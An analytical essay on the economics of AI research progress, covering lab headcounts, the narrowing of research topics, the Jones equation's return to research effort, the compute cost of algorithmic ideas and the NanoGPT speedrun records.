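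Job adverts are a loose guide to who already works at a company. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a single advert for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. The mix of jobs advertised also depends on the parent company. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a personal newsletter, counted 36 per cent of DeepMind's open jobs as research and 6 per cent as sales. DeepMind needs few sales people of its own because Google has a sales organisation.

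Anthropic's own breakdown of its staff is a better guide. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarises a company report, puts technical employees at 56 per cent of the total in 2026, down from 61 per cent a year earlier. If that share held in September, Anthropic had just under 3,000 technical employees, including engineers who build products. Total staff has grown about 2.7-fold a year since the end of 2024. Allowing for the falling share, technical staff has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Total headcount therefore greatly overstates the number of people doing research at Anthropic, but only slightly overstates the growth of its technical staff.

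A laboratory can also grow by hiring researchers from other companies, which may give those researchers more chips and more freedom but doesn't increase the total number of AI researchers. Nearly half of the people OpenAI hired over three years came from Apple, Google, Microsoft or Meta, according to Business Chief.

Headcount can understate research effort too, now that AI agents do some of the work. In August 2026, agents in Anthropic's research teams worked 19 hours for every hour worked by a person, Financial Express reports. By April, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly wage bill excluding share-based pay, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. However, an hour of agent work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, customer prices are higher than computing costs, and Anthropic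 has reason to stress such figures because it is about to sell shares. Junior people also fell from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires, so the company may add fewer people without reducing its research.

### The field outside the laboratories

No reliable count of the world's AI researchers exists, and even national counts depend heavily on the definition. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimate that about 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. They trained a program to pick out job adverts for people who build AI, then assumed that the share of AI developers in each occupation matches the share of its adverts that are for AI development. For example, 52 per cent of adverts for data scientists were for AI development, so they counted about half of all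 data scientists. The centre's older method, which counted whole occupations, would give nearly 28 million.

Even the smaller number is far too large to use as a count of AI researchers. The most common occupations it covers are data scientist and data engineer, and many of these workers apply known methods to a company's records. Adverts for AI developers fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, along with adverts for technical workers in general. Adverts for AI developers have grown since 2024 and reached about 331,000 in 2025.

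Conference submissions come closer to measuring research. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received about 3,200 papers in 2017, 10,400 in 2022 and 21,600 in 2025. Its submissions grew by a little over a quarter a year both before and after ChatGPT. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) grew much faster, from about 3,400 submissions for its 2022 meeting to about 19,000 for 2026. Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, so one piece of work can count several times, and chatbots have made papers quicker to write. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, so paper counts are a poor measure of research at the laboratories with the most compute.

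### Keywords became more concentrated

Lu and colleagues measured the narrowing of attention after 2017 with the Gini coefficient, which economists use mostly for incomes. It is 0 if everybody earns the same and approaches 1 if one person earns almost everything. Here keywords take the place of people, and the number of papers that share a keyword takes the place of income:

Gini coefficient = 2 × (sum of each keyword's rank × its number of papers) ÷ (number of keywords × total of those paper counts) − (number of keywords + 1) ÷ number of keywords

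The rarest keyword has rank 1, and the rank rises with frequency. The coefficient is 0.10 if four keywords occur in 2, 2, 3 and 3 papers, and 0.45 if they occur in 1, 1, 1 and 7.

For each abstract, the researchers chose as keywords the ten words that were most frequent relative to how common they were in that year's other abstracts. The Gini coefficient of keyword counts, a measure of inequality, stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. This means that the average gap between the counts of two randomly picked keywords grew from 52 to 66 per cent of the average count. The rise also appears with five or fifteen words per abstract. Citations became more unequal too. Their coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly.

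Researchers' attention began to narrow five years before ChatGPT, so the investment boom can't have started the narrowing, though it may have kept it going. AlexNet had not changed the keyword coefficient.

**The coefficient covers all of computer science.** Between 2017 and 2025, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 to over 55 per cent. This alone could raise the coefficient, because more papers would share AI vocabulary even if AI researchers spread their attention exactly as before. The AI category also includes spam detection, image sharpening, robots for schools and QR codes, so a move into AI is not necessarily a move into language models.

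Lu and colleagues also followed individual authors. They labelled each author AI, systems or theory for every year in which the author published, according to the subject of most of that year's papers. They found 918,862 changes of label between 1990 and 2025, 53.8 per cent of them to AI. The other 46.2 per cent could all have been departures from AI, so the net gain could be as small as about 70,000 changes among 3.7 million authors. It would be larger if many people moved between systems and theory. An author who alternates between AI and systems each year is also counted as changing label every year.

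Which researchers switch to AI could affect the supply of ideas, because experienced people may bring methods that AI researchers don't know. The paper describes the typical switcher as mid-career and says that the chance of switching peaks at age 31.8. But it defines age as years since an author's first publication, which would put the peak more than three decades into a career. Either the description or the number is wrong, so it is unclear whether AI is attracting young researchers or professors near retirement.

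### Ideas that appear and disappear

When Lu and colleagues count nouns as ideas, a noun qualifies in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is dead after failing to qualify for three years in a row, though it can become active again. The number of active ideas is the number of nouns that have ever qualified, minus the dead ones.

The share of new nouns jumped and then fell after both AlexNet and the Transformer. Lu and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of active ideas in each cycle, and they report the falls after breakthroughs as drops below that curve. The latest drop began while the field was still expanding.

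The evidence is weakest for the latest drop. The data come from December 2025, so no noun can qualify for 2025, since that would require papers from 2026. A noun can qualify for 2024 only through papers from 2025, and databases take months to add a year's papers. Suppose a noun occurs in nine papers in 2024 and fifteen in 2025. It fails for 2023 and 2024 because of the nine, and for 2025 because the next year is missing, so it would be counted as dead even though its use was recovering. Unless Lu and colleagues left out the last years, the two-year rule alone would make the number of active ideas fall at the end.

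The curves are fitted to little data. Each has six adjustable parameters, and the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, has six yearly values. A curve that flexible can fit almost any series, so a good fit is not evidence that the number of ideas follows an S-shape. The claim that cycles are getting shorter is based on three cycles. The years after 2022 have no curve of their own because they are part of the Transformer cycle.

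The method is biased against the conclusion in one respect. As the number of papers grows, any given noun is more likely to appear in ten of them, so the count of active ideas should rise even if researchers are no more inventive. A real fall in the count while the number of papers grows would therefore be striking.

Counts of new nouns miss some of the most important gains in AI research. DeepMind's 2022 finding about training data, for example, needed no new word, since "parameter" and "token" were already common. The noun "attention" was also in use long before 2017, when attention became the Transformer's central method. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted phrases instead of single nouns. Counting phrases helps with a case like "attention" but not with DeepMind's finding.

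Even taken at face value, the results don't show that AI has run out of ideas. AI produced more new nouns and lost fewer than the rest of computer science after each breakthrough, and its lead in new nouns widened. In the other subfields, the rate of new nouns fell below its pre-2012 level, so some of the decline may come from subfields that people left.

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules, went through a similar rise and fall after cryo-electron microscopy, a way of photographing frozen molecules. A second rise began when AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, first appeared in 2018. This rise brought back many old nouns but added few new ones. Lu and colleagues think AlphaFold let biologists return to questions they had nearly given up on. Counting only new ideas would have missed most of this replenishment.

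### What earlier studies found

*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) covers only AI, so it avoids the problem that AI's share of computer science was growing. It sorted AI papers from a public preprint server by topic and measured how varied the topics were. It found that variety had stagnated in the years before 2020 while the number of papers grew. Papers with company authors had more influence than university papers and covered a narrower range of topics, concentrating on methods that need large amounts of data and compute.

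Stagnation is a milder result than the sharp narrowing that Lu and colleagues report. But the two studies used different data and measures, and both date the change to around the time of the Transformer or soon after. Together they make it fairly likely that AI research effort has grown much faster than the range of things researchers try. Neither provides much evidence about work that companies never publish.

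Chu and Evans (2021) offer an explanation in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, which covers 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The more papers a field publishes in a year, the more its citations go to papers that are already famous, and the less likely a new paper is to become one of them. They suggest that readers who can't keep up fall back on work everybody knows, so a good new idea may go unnoticed when thousands of others appear at the same time. Evans also worked on the study with Lu, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

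### More people looking in the same places

A field can explore fewer research directions as it grows if most researchers crowd into the popular ones. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 directions at random, they try 63 on average, because some pick the same one. If the field grows to 1,000 researchers, and 970 of them crowd into ten popular directions while 30 pick at random among the other 90, they try only 36 on average.

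| Researchers | How they choose | Directions tried | Value if popular ones are worth 10 and the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at random | 63 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 970 crowd into ten popular directions | 36 | 126 |
| 1,000 | evenly | 100 | 190 |

The last column allows for popular directions being popular because they are better. In that case, the crowded field finds slightly more of value than the small one, although it tries far fewer things. It still finds much less than it would if its members had spread out, and most of what it misses is in directions that few people have explored.

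The table is based on the assumption that one person is enough to settle whether a direction works, which is often false. It may take hundreds of engineers working on one large language model to find out how good a method is. People who work on the same kind of model also share code, compare results on the same tests and correct each other's mistakes. If each popular direction needs a hundred people, 970 researchers in ten directions are not too many. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but worry that the next breakthrough may have to combine ideas that nobody is still working on. For decades, only a minority of researchers kept working on neural networks.

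Whether it is efficient for so many researchers to work on language models also depends on why they do so. They may expect larger gains there or an easier time with reviewers and employers, and papers and job adverts look the same in both cases. Laboratories that keep their failures secret may also repeat one another's failed experiments. AI agents could make this duplication worse, since copies of the same model may suggest similar experiments to every researcher who asks.

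Peer review may also push researchers towards popular topics. Across 73,089 reviews, reviewers' self-reported confidence in their judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. A reviewer who doesn't know a subject may prefer a paper that resembles others. Part of the fall could come from a change in the mix of conferences, since all the reviews from before 2021 came from ICLR and dozens of other conferences were added later. However, Lu and colleagues found the fall at both AI and non-AI conferences.

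Lu and colleagues also simulated a rule, now common at AI conferences, that people who submit more papers must review more. In the simulation, five of 100 scientists submit ten times as many papers as the others, so they do a large share of the reviewing, and they favour papers close to their own taste. The accepted papers then cluster around those five scientists' interests. This result follows largely from the settings, which give a mismatch with the reviewer's taste seven and a half times the weight of a paper's quality, and Lu and colleagues call it an illustration rather than a prediction. A conference could avoid this effect by using more knowledgeable reviewers or reserving places for unusual work.

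## Estimates of the return to research effort

Laboratories have multiplied their staff and computing power since 2022, and many of the new researchers work on the same few topics. Headcounts alone can't show whether the easy gains are running out, because that also depends on what the extra effort achieved. Economists compare how fast an industry's results grow with how fast its research effort grows, usually starting from the equation in Charles Jones's 1995 model.

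### The Jones equation

Three researchers at Epoch AI, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation as:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

For AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency and I for research effort. The constant θ (theta) sets the general pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles growth. If it is below 1, some of the extra people and chips duplicate others' work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If β is zero, each doubling of efficiency takes as much effort as the last, and if β is positive, each takes more.

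Suppose λ and β are both 1, efficiency is tripling every year, and laboratories stop adding people and chips. Efficiency still doubles in the first year, but it rises by only about 50% in the second and 33% in the third. To keep tripling efficiency, laboratories would have to triple their research effort every year.

The return to research effort is λ ÷ β, and one can find it without knowing either number. Taking logarithms of the equation gives:

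ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ + λ × ln I − β × ln A

As time passes, ln I rises at the growth rate of I, and ln A rises at the growth rate of A. The left side therefore changes each year by:

λ × (growth rate of I) − β × (growth rate of A)

If efficiency grows at a steady pace, this change is zero and the two terms are equal. Rearranging them gives the ratio that Cunningham and colleagues use:

return to research effort = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I

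They derive it without assuming that λ and β stay the same for ever.

### Returns from 0.4 to 2.1

Epoch AI estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, by Cottier and colleagues' estimate. If staff grew 2.5-fold and had a weight of one third, and experimental compute grew as fast as the stock of chips and had a weight of two thirds, then:

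growth rate of research effort = ⅓ × ln 2.5 + ⅔ × ln 3.3 = 0.305 + 0.796 = 1.10

That is a threefold rise a year, since ln 3 is also 1.10.

Estimates of efficiency growth differ far more. Some cover only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Of these, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found growth of 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest ones. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) found that compute requirements halved every eight months, which implies nearly threefold growth a year.

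Other estimates include stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker put the total at 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI put it at tenfold in 2026. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* arrives at ninefold by multiplying threefold growth from pretraining by a further threefold from later improvements, the latter an informal estimate by Anthropic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models that took different tests on a single scale, now called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its estimate is about sixfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*.

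Dividing each rate, on the logarithmic scale, by 1.10 gives the return:

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency growth a year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
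| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | all stages | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | scores on many tests | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | all stages | 9-fold | 2.0 |
| Anson Ho | all stages | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Most of the spread comes from how many stages an estimate covers and how large the models are. Estimates also differ because researchers don't observe efficiency directly. They work out how much a model's extra compute should have improved it and credit the rest to better algorithms. If they underestimate the compute, they overestimate the contribution of algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

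This method also counts better training data as efficiency. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Laboratories buy some of their data from outside companies, but the formula for research effort leaves out those purchases. The estimates that cover all stages may therefore credit researchers with gains that came from purchased data.

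The formula counts all of a laboratory's research staff, so the efficiency figure should ideally cover every stage they work on. This is a reason to use the estimates of 3.5-fold and above, but they are also the least certain. The 1.5-fold figure is a poor fit because the leading laboratories aim their research at large models. A return of about 1, which Cunningham and colleagues also use, is a reasonable central guess, and the true figure could well be higher.

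The assumptions about effort affect the estimate less. If a laboratory's compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, threefold efficiency growth gives a return of 0.9 instead of 1.0. If the number of researchers grows by only 25% a year, as NeurIPS submissions have, the return is 1.3.

The effort figure may be out of date. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large that share is, so Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure. If research effort is now growing faster than that, the return has fallen unless efficiency growth has sped up too.

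The difference between a return of 1 and a return of 2 decides how close AI systems are to sustaining progress in AI without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if:

return × 6.5 × (rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index) > 1

The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when efficiency multiplies by about 2.7. With a return of 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025, which comes to only 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high. But with a return of 2.1, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough.

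### Progress per unit of effort

A return of about 1 seems more encouraging than the best-known finding on this subject. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied industries, products and firms and found research productivity falling sharply everywhere they looked. Their main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

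They define research productivity differently from the return:

research productivity = growth rate of A ÷ I

This measure divides the growth of the results by the *amount* of research effort, whereas the return divides it by the *growth* of effort. Suppose research effort triples every year. In the steady case below, efficiency also triples every year, while in the slowing case its growth falls.

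| Year | Effort | Steady: efficiency growth | Productivity | Return | Slowing: efficiency growth | Productivity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.0 | 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3-fold | 0.37 | 1.0 | 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 3-fold | 0.12 | 1.0 | 1.5-fold | 0.05 | 0.4 |

In the steady case, research productivity falls by a factor of three each year while the return to research effort stays at 1.0. The two figures are consistent because each tripling of efficiency takes three times as much work as the one before, and the laboratories triple their work each year.

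An easy gain takes little effort relative to its effect, but research productivity does not account for how much that effect is worth. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of developing a leading model rose from $4 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to $90 million for GPT-4 in 2023. A method that cut this cost by a tenth would have saved $0.4 million on GPT-3 and $9 million on GPT-4, an increase of about 2.8-fold a year. If finding such a method took three times as much effort each year, the savings per unit of effort would have fallen only slightly each year.

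This holds only while spending on models keeps growing. If a laboratory's training bill stopped rising while its research effort kept tripling every year, a 10 per cent saving would cost three times as much to find as the year before but be worth no more. The easy gains would run out quickly, even with a steady return.

Research productivity is therefore a poor test of whether researchers have used up the easy gains, because it falls in any field that grows quickly without speeding up its progress. A return that fell every year, as in the slowing case, would be much better evidence, but nobody has published yearly figures for research effort at the leading laboratories. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* covers 2012 to 2023, so most of its data predate the boom. Many of the higher estimates describe later years and count more stages. Comparing them would make the return seem to rise,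 but much of the difference could come from the extra stages.

### Checking the ratio against fuller data

The ratio of growth rates can give a badly wrong estimate of the return when progress isn't steady. Erdil and colleagues tested it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with good public records. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in speed, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and effort by 23 per cent, so the ratio gives a return of 2.4. But when they fitted the whole Jones equation to about 255 measurements, they found a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a return of 0.83.

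The fitted values explain the gap. By the derivation above, the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency was falling by about 17 per cent a year (0.39 × 23 − 0.48 × 55 ≈ −17). Stockfish was improving faster than its developers' effort could sustain, so the simple ratio, which assumes steady growth, overstated the return to that effort.

For AI, the measured return may instead be too low. If research effort began growing faster after ChatGPT, efficiency growth would take time to catch up, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth would understate the return during the boom. With effort tripling every year, about two thirds of the gap would close within a year if λ is 1, and within two and a half years if λ is 0.4, as for Stockfish. A low return in 2023 or 2024 would therefore be weak evidence that the easy gains had been used up, but a low return in 2026 would be stronger evidence.

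Stockfish also shows how hard it is to prove that effort causes progress. Erdil and colleagues found a statistically significant link between the number of tests and the gains, but developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. The ideas would then explain both the tests and the progress. The same could be true of AI, since investors put money into the field because it is doing well.

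They also estimated the return in four other fields of software, including SAT solvers and linear programming. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Return | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
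| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Erdil and colleagues had one figure for efficiency growth in each field, so their results depend heavily on their starting assumptions. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. Leaving out computing power probably makes their estimated returns for the two AI fields too high. In computer vision, their figures imply that the number of authors nearly doubled every year. Compute per training run doubled about every six months over the same period, according to Sevilla and colleagues. If experimental compute grew that fast and had a weight of two thirds in research effort, the return in computer vision would drop from 1.4 to about 0.8.

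For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a return of about 0.3. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the same data, which cover 1948 to 2014, and got about 0.25. But the equation fitted almost as well when they assumed that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. The number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so smoothly that the 66 yearly observations contained only about as much information on λ and β as three independent ones. This casts doubt on the estimates for the economy. Estimates for AI could have the same problem, because both series are also smooth and are much shorter.

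### Can chips replace researchers?

The spending weights in the formula for research effort reflect what laboratories now pay for staff and compute. They could mislead if a laboratory can't use more chips without more people, or the reverse. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and staff can replace each other, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at whether laboratories used much more compute per employee when pay rose relative to the price of compute, as would be expected if chips can replace researchers.

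In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, a 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with 2.6 per cent more compute per employee, so chips and people looked like good substitutes. They then allowed for the possibility that researchers must test ideas on AI models nearly as large as the best ones, which would mean that the same number of tests needs more compute with each new generation. In this version the response was −0.1, which is effectively zero, and chips could not replace people at all.

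Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and they can't tell from their data. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a laboratory can run, which is one of the things they wanted to study. The ratio has probably changed, since development took a much larger share of the compute for Olmo 3 than for an earlier Olmo project. Their staff numbers also include sales and support workers.

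The estimated return depends heavily on which version is used. If only near-full-size experiments count and their number stays constant, research effort grows only because laboratories hire more people. With staff growing 2.5-fold a year and weighted at one third, effort grows about 1.4-fold a year, and threefold efficiency growth would mean a return of 3.6. Good ideas would then be plentiful, but testing them would take a lot of compute. An easy gain has to be easy to test as well as to find, so the calculation that counts all the compute used is better for this purpose.

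### Test scores near the ceiling

A more direct argument for shrinking returns compares spending with test results. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. The yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. El Louadi concludes that returns are diminishing, and that AI progress depends on ever larger inputs from people instead of AI improving itself.

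Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. OpenAI reported a score of about 86 per cent for GPT-4 in March 2023, which left the best models only about 14 points to gain. Later models could not repeat the 16-point improvement of 2021, however good they were.

Yearly gains in test scores shrink well before scores reach 100 per cent, even when progress is steady. If a model starts by answering half the questions correctly and its odds of a correct answer multiply by 2.7 every year, its scores over five years are 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 per cent. The yearly gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points look like a collapse, but the number of mistakes still falls by roughly half or more every year.

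Gains on MMLU would therefore shrink whether progress were steady or slowing down. The spending figures are weak too. El Louadi took them from PitchBook, CB Insights and McKinsey. The first two mainly track investment deals, so the figures may include a lot of money that never paid for research. Even if the test and the spending data were perfect, higher spending for each point gained would show only that research productivity had fallen, which also happens when progress is steady.

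The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by combining many tests. Ho and colleagues estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability together, so they can compare two models that never took the same test. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, the index keeps rising as long as the best models are still below the ceiling on some of its tests. It can also be useful for measuring the speed of progress even if the tests leave out some skills that matter in practice.

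On its capability index, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167. The best models gained about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and have gained about 16 points a year since. Gains on MMLU shrank between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while overall capability kept rising. However, the index depends on the quality of its tests, and developers may train their models for the kinds of question that tests contain.

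A rising index doesn't prove that research is still productive, because larger training runs also raise it. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 implies that a 16-point gain takes nearly a twelvefold increase in compute and algorithmic efficiency combined. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, algorithms contributed a factor of 2.3 to 2.9, and the return was between 0.8 and 1.0. But the same calculation for the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5 leaves almost nothing for algorithms, which is hard to believe because Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold efficiency growth from the same index. Subtracting one uncertain growth rate from another is too imprecise to show whether the return has risen or fallen since 2022.

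## What successful algorithmic ideas cost to find

Industry-wide growth rates are too uncertain to show whether easy gains remain. A more direct approach is to measure what each successful idea cost to find and how much it saved. One study has estimated the cost of several dozen ideas, another has measured the savings from a few, and a public contest provides rough estimates of both for one small model.

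### Thirty-six ideas in open models

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 ideas used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Both came out in 2024, and their developers described them in unusual detail. For each idea, Barnett went to the paper that introduced it and added up the calculations used to train every model the researchers built for it. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips they used.

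By this measure the Transformer cost very little to find. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations. An H100 running at 30 per cent of its top speed would finish that in 37 hours, which would cost $74 at $2 an hour. The last column of the table converts some of Barnett's estimates to dollars in the same way.

| Idea | Year | Calculations | Cost on H100s |
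|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $75 |
| Rotary embedding, which encodes word order | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 |
| Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $190,000 |
| FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,200 |
| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs | 2023 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $3,500 |
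| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | $710,000 |

The original researchers paid more for computing because chips have since improved. At the pace of improvement that Cottier and colleagues assumed, the Transformer's $75 of computing would have cost about $1,400 in 2017. Salaries would have cost far more.

Nine of the 36 ideas needed very little computation. Most of them spread the same work over many chips, so researchers could check the result without training a full model. They still needed the chips, and one of them, ZeRO, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

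Among the other ideas, the number of calculations per idea grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a likely range of 1.9 to 3.4. Computing power per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost per idea nearly doubled annually. This is what one would expect if researchers had used up the cheap ideas.

But there are two reasons to doubt that depletion is the cause. First, Barnett shows that groups with faster chips used more calculations, and people with large machines may run large experiments because they can. Second, the value of an idea rose about 2.8-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, as models became more expensive to develop, while its dollar cost rose only about 2.6-fold a year even at the top of Barnett's range. A typical idea may therefore have been as good a bargain in 2023 as in 2020 if it saved the same percentage, but Barnett did not measure the savings.

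He wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting compute, so he counted the ideas that could have been developed under a cap. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. The true share may be higher, because researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute.

That half is an average over ten years, and most of it comes from the older ideas. By Barnett's figures, 17 of the 22 ideas from before 2023 took less than 2 × 10²¹ calculations, roughly what GPT-2 took. Only 4 of the 14 ideas from 2023 and 2024 did, and three of those were ways of spreading work over many chips. If the trends continue, the median idea in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Leaving out ideas that need hardly any calculations, the median idea will need 10²⁴ calculations, which would cost nearly $2 million on today's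 chips.

The change may be smaller than it looks. Developers tend to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 ideas in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, all in 2024. A company with a large cluster will test its own ideas at a scale no university could, even if a smaller test would have been enough.

### Two ideas and most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured how much compute some well-known ideas save. They trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and calculated how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the compute.

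The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes in one model, they measured a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the gains that individual papers report will therefore overestimate the total.

A factor of 7.9 is tiny next to the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* had estimated. To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

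Transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)

The floor is the loss that remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage increases with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a poor score and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By these curves, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

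Extending the curves to 2023 training budgets gives the Transformer a 352-fold gain over the LSTM. The Chinchilla rule adds a factor of 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of the total. The total is very uncertain because the largest experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute in a 2023 run. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, though the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of the gain throughout that range.

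The idea in the table above that took the least compute to find therefore produced by far the largest gain. If a few ideas produce most of the gains, the average cost of finding an idea matters less than how often such ideas turn up, and two in a decade are too few to tell whether they have become rarer.

These results also affect estimates of the return to research effort. Suppose developers stop inventing things and only train larger Transformers. Their efficiency would keep rising every year relative to the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over it grows with model size, but would not rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a case like this, in which efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year against the LSTM and not at all against the Transformer. Some of the measured progress since 2022 may therefore come from discoveries made in 2017,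 which would make new ideas seem more plentiful than they are.

### A race to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants must use eight H100 GPUs and train on FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. According to the contest's code page, *modded-nanogpt*, the clock stops when the model's loss on unseen text reaches 3.28. The organisers took that target from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

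| Date | Record | Times faster than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | |
| 6 June 2024 | 31 min 24 s | 1.4 |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | 10 |
| July 2025 | about 3 min | 1.0 |
| About October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 1.3 |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 1.6 |

The figures for 2025 come from a contestant's post, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The record time halved about every two months for the first eight months, stayed flat for the next six, and then halved about every seven or eight months after July 2025.

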